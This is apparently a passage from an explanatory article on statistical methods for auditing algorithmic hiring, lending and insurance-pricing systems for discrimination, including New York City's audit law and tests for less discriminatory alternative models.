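Combining records can hide discrimination too. Suppose the first employer selects 80 percent of Green applicants and 60 percent of Blue ones, and the second selects 20 percent of Green applicants and 15 percent of Blue ones. If three-quarters of Blue applicants and one-quarter of Green applicants apply to the first employer, and the rest apply to the second, the combined rates are 49 percent for Blue and 35 percent for Green. Both employers favour Green applicants, but the combined rates make them appear to favour Blue ones.

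When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity if an employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but Green scores are one and a half times as spread out. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer sets a cut-off that 16 percent of Green applicants pass, only 7 percent of Blue applicants pass it, and the ratio is about 0.42.

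### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software falls under the law, so the missing audits don't prove that the other companies broke it.

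Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. An audit with many small groups is likely to contain a low ratio by chance, and differences in qualifications could explain other low ratios, so the 53 percent is not an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

Some audits hardly tested the tool. When real data are scarce, auditors may use test data, and 16 percent of the reports did. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so the audit could not have detected a biased tool.

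Missing information about applicants' race or sex was a more common problem, affecting 83 percent of the audits. The rules tell auditors to leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If a group has n known applicants, k of whom the tool selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

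k / (n + x) and (k + x) / (n + x)

The city's worked example shows how wide this range can be. It has 390 Black applicants, of whom the tool selected 170, and 250 people of unknown race or sex. The reported impact ratio is 0.84. In the extreme case where all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, holding the White selection rate fixed. If only 38 of them were Black, in line with their share of known applicants, and the tool selected none of those 38, the ratio would be 0.77, still below four-fifths.

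Under the extreme assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when Gerchick and colleagues assumed the missing people had the same mix of groups as the others. Even so, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases".

### Groups too small to judge

In the same worked example, the tool selected seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90, so a single decision can move a small group across the four-fifths line.

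False alarms are common in groups of this size. If a tool selects half of all applicants without regard to group, a group of 17 will have an impact ratio below 0.8 about one time in six. With large groups, the four-fifths rule can miss gaps that chance could not plausibly explain. If a tool selects 50 percent of 10,000 Green applicants and 41 percent of 10,000 Blue ones, the ratio is 0.82, which passes.

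A significance test limits the false alarms but may have little chance of detecting a real gap. With 100 applicants in each group, an auditor would detect the invented lenders' 20-point gap almost nine times in ten. With 17 in each group, the chance is about one in four. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes calculating the smallest gap that an audit could detect in each group and marking the groups that are too small to judge. New York's rules instead let auditors calculate impact ratios without groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but people in those groups lose whatever protection the audit offers.

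### Official reviews of the law

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When the staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department that enforces the law.

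DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 DCWP had more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. Stricter enforcement should lead to more audits, with fewer omissions. But an employer could follow every rule and still publish a ratio that can't distinguish lender A from lender B, because the law does not require auditors to control for qualifications or examine how the people selected performed.

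### When an algorithm always gives the same answer

The EU's AI Act classes hiring and credit-scoring software as high-risk and tells developers of such systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not prescribe a measure or a threshold. Colorado and New York State want insurers to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate, and the proposed tests use regressions that control for legitimate risk factors.

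Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, found a flaw in how auditors usually calculate the uncertainty in these regressions. The standard formula assumes that each price differs from the regression's prediction by random noise. But pricing software is usually deterministic, so it always gives the same customer profile the same price. The differences arise because the auditor's simple equation can't reproduce the insurer's complicated one, and these differences may follow patterns related to race. The usual margins of error can therefore be too narrow or too wide.

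Huang and Hooker demonstrated this with quotes ProPublica collected from 34 car insurers in Illinois, for one driver profile across 923 zip codes. The corrected standard errors for the racial price gap ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones. The gaps were large enough that the correction did not change the main finding. All 34 insurers charged $34 to $158 more a year in mostly non-White zip codes, after controls for the average cost of claims in the area and whether it was in Chicago.

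The correction mattered much more in a test for *proxy discrimination*, in which a factor such as area risk stands in for race. The auditor fits one regression without race and another with it, then checks how much the coefficient on area risk changes. Auditors usually calculate the standard error of this change as if the two coefficients came from separate samples, but both come from the same quotes, so most of their errors cancel out in the difference between them. The correct standard error was about 92 percent smaller on average. With it, the number of insurers with a statistically significant change rose from zero to 34. For 16 of them, the coefficient also changed by more than 10 percent, the minimum that Huang and Hooker had set for flagging a company.

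A more precise estimate can still be biased. The regressions controlled for only two factors, and the insurance industry objected that the average cost of claims in an area is a poor measure of each company's own risk. If claims in minority areas cost more for a reason missing from the data, that would increase both the price gap and the change in the coefficient. Obtaining a quote for every customer would eliminate sampling error but not this problem. Huang and Hooker therefore present the results as an illustration of their method, not as proof that any insurer discriminated.

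They also propose a better rule for reaching a verdict. A company passes only if the whole margin of error lies within a stated tolerance, and fails only if the whole margin lies outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information", so a company can't pass simply because the auditor collected too little data. Halving the distance between the true gap and the tolerance limit quadruples the sample the auditor needs.

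The choice of tolerance can still decide the result. One insurer, Garrison, charged about 9 percent more in minority areas. It would pass a four-fifths standard, which allows one group's price to be up to 25 percent higher than the other's, but it fails the 5 percent limit in Colorado's draft rules.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Lawyers call the workable alternative that can win a disparate-impact case a *less discriminatory alternative*. For an AI system, this is another model that serves the same business goal about as well but produces a smaller gap between groups.

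This approach avoids part of the argument over hidden factors, because the auditor doesn't have to explain the original gap. Suppose half of the people with low reserves in each group have always paid their rent on time, and only 3 percent of that half would default. In the other half, 37 percent would default, so the average is still 20 percent. Lender A could keep its current rule but also approve people with low reserves and a good rent record.

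| Lender A's rule | Green approved | Blue approved | Gap | Default rate, Green / Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or middling reserves | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 3.5% / 3.5% |
| The same, plus low reserves with a good rent record | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 3.4% / 3.4% |

The new rule halves the gap and slightly reduces defaults, so lender A doesn't need a 20-point gap to run its business. This is true whether Blue people have lower reserves because of unfair pay, age or something nobody recorded. The comparison doesn't show that lender A treated anyone differently because of their group, so it can't replace a test for disparate treatment.

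*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether such an improvement exists. The analyst first specifies how to measure fairness and accuracy, and which kinds of model are acceptable. The test then has four steps.

1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to search for a model that is fairer than the current one and at least as accurate for both groups.
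3. Use the other part to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. An analyst who used the same data for both steps could mistake a lucky fit for a better model.
4. Repeat with new random divisions and take the median p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could produce a result. For a 5 percent significance level, the median must be below 2.5 percent.

Repeating the test also makes it harder for an analyst to choose a division of the data that gives the result they want. Auerbach and colleagues applied the method to software that a hospital used to select patients for an intensive care-management programme. They rejected the hypothesis that nobody could make the software both fairer and more accurate. Large gains in fairness were possible without any loss of accuracy. Failing to reject the hypothesis would have been less informative, because the search might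 have missed a better model.

### What the search still needs

The method requires the true outcome for everyone in the sample. A hospital can observe patients' later health whether or not they joined the programme, although joining may have changed it. Lender A could not know that people with low reserves and a good rent record default only 3 percent of the time until it had tried approving them. Searching only among approved borrowers would leave out the people whom a better rule might include. Approving some applicants at random would help here, as it would with other outcome tests.

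A biased outcome can mislead the search too. If managers underrate Blue employees, a hiring model that selects more of them will look less accurate, and the analyst may wrongly reject it. The business goal used to judge performance must also be the same for both groups. Lender B already accepts a 3.5 percent default rate among Green borrowers, so it cannot defend its double standard on the grounds that ending it would raise the default rate among Blue borrowers from 2.0 to 3.5 percent.

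The plaintiff usually has to find the alternative, which is difficult when the defendant treats its model and training data as trade secrets. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show, with fewer resources, that an alternative exists. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models that balance accuracy and fairness differently, then uses a formula to predict the best combinations of the two that a model as large as the defendant's could achieve. If the defendant's model is clearly worse than those combinations, a fairer model with similar performance should be possible.

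The plaintiff would still need test data with outcomes, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the defendant's model and training set. Cen and colleagues have tried the formula only on artificial data, and they measure fairness by demographic parity. The formula is a promising way to decide whether a full search is worth doing, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

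Privacy rules can restrict the data further. Zaccour and colleagues note that an organisation can add random noise to totals, such as the number of approvals in each group, without making them much less accurate. Totals may be enough to calculate an impact ratio, but an auditor needs individual records to add controls or search for a better model.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Workers can still sue, because the order did not repeal the Civil Rights Act, whose employment provisions have explicitly covered disparate impact since 1991. Courts disagree about whether to consider if a gap is large enough to matter in practice. A 2017 review that Auerbach and colleagues cite found that six federal appeals courts considered this and three opposed doing so.

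### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can ask six questions about any fairness audit. The middle column gives the answers for an audit that does only what New York City's rules require.

| Question | A minimal New York City audit | What the reviewer should request |
|---|---|---|
| Which definition of discrimination does the result measure? | A raw gap in selection or scoring rates | A definition and matching controls, both chosen before the analysis |
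| What did the system see that the auditor did not? | Every qualification, and often which employer or job the person applied to | A list of all inputs, and complete files for a random sample of applicants |
| Could the decision, or discrimination itself, have influenced a control? | No controls | The time at which the system wrote each field, and results with and without doubtful fields |
| Whose outcomes are missing? | Everyone's, because the audit does not examine later performance | Outcomes for selected people, and for some people whom the system would have rejected |
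| How strong would a hidden factor have to be to change the verdict? | No calculation | Results for a range of strengths, including the worst case for people of unknown group |
| How large a gap could the test have missed? | No margin of error | The smallest gap that the audit could detect in each group |

If the auditor can't answer a question that could reverse the result, the reviewer should record the audit as inconclusive, even if every published ratio is above 0.8.
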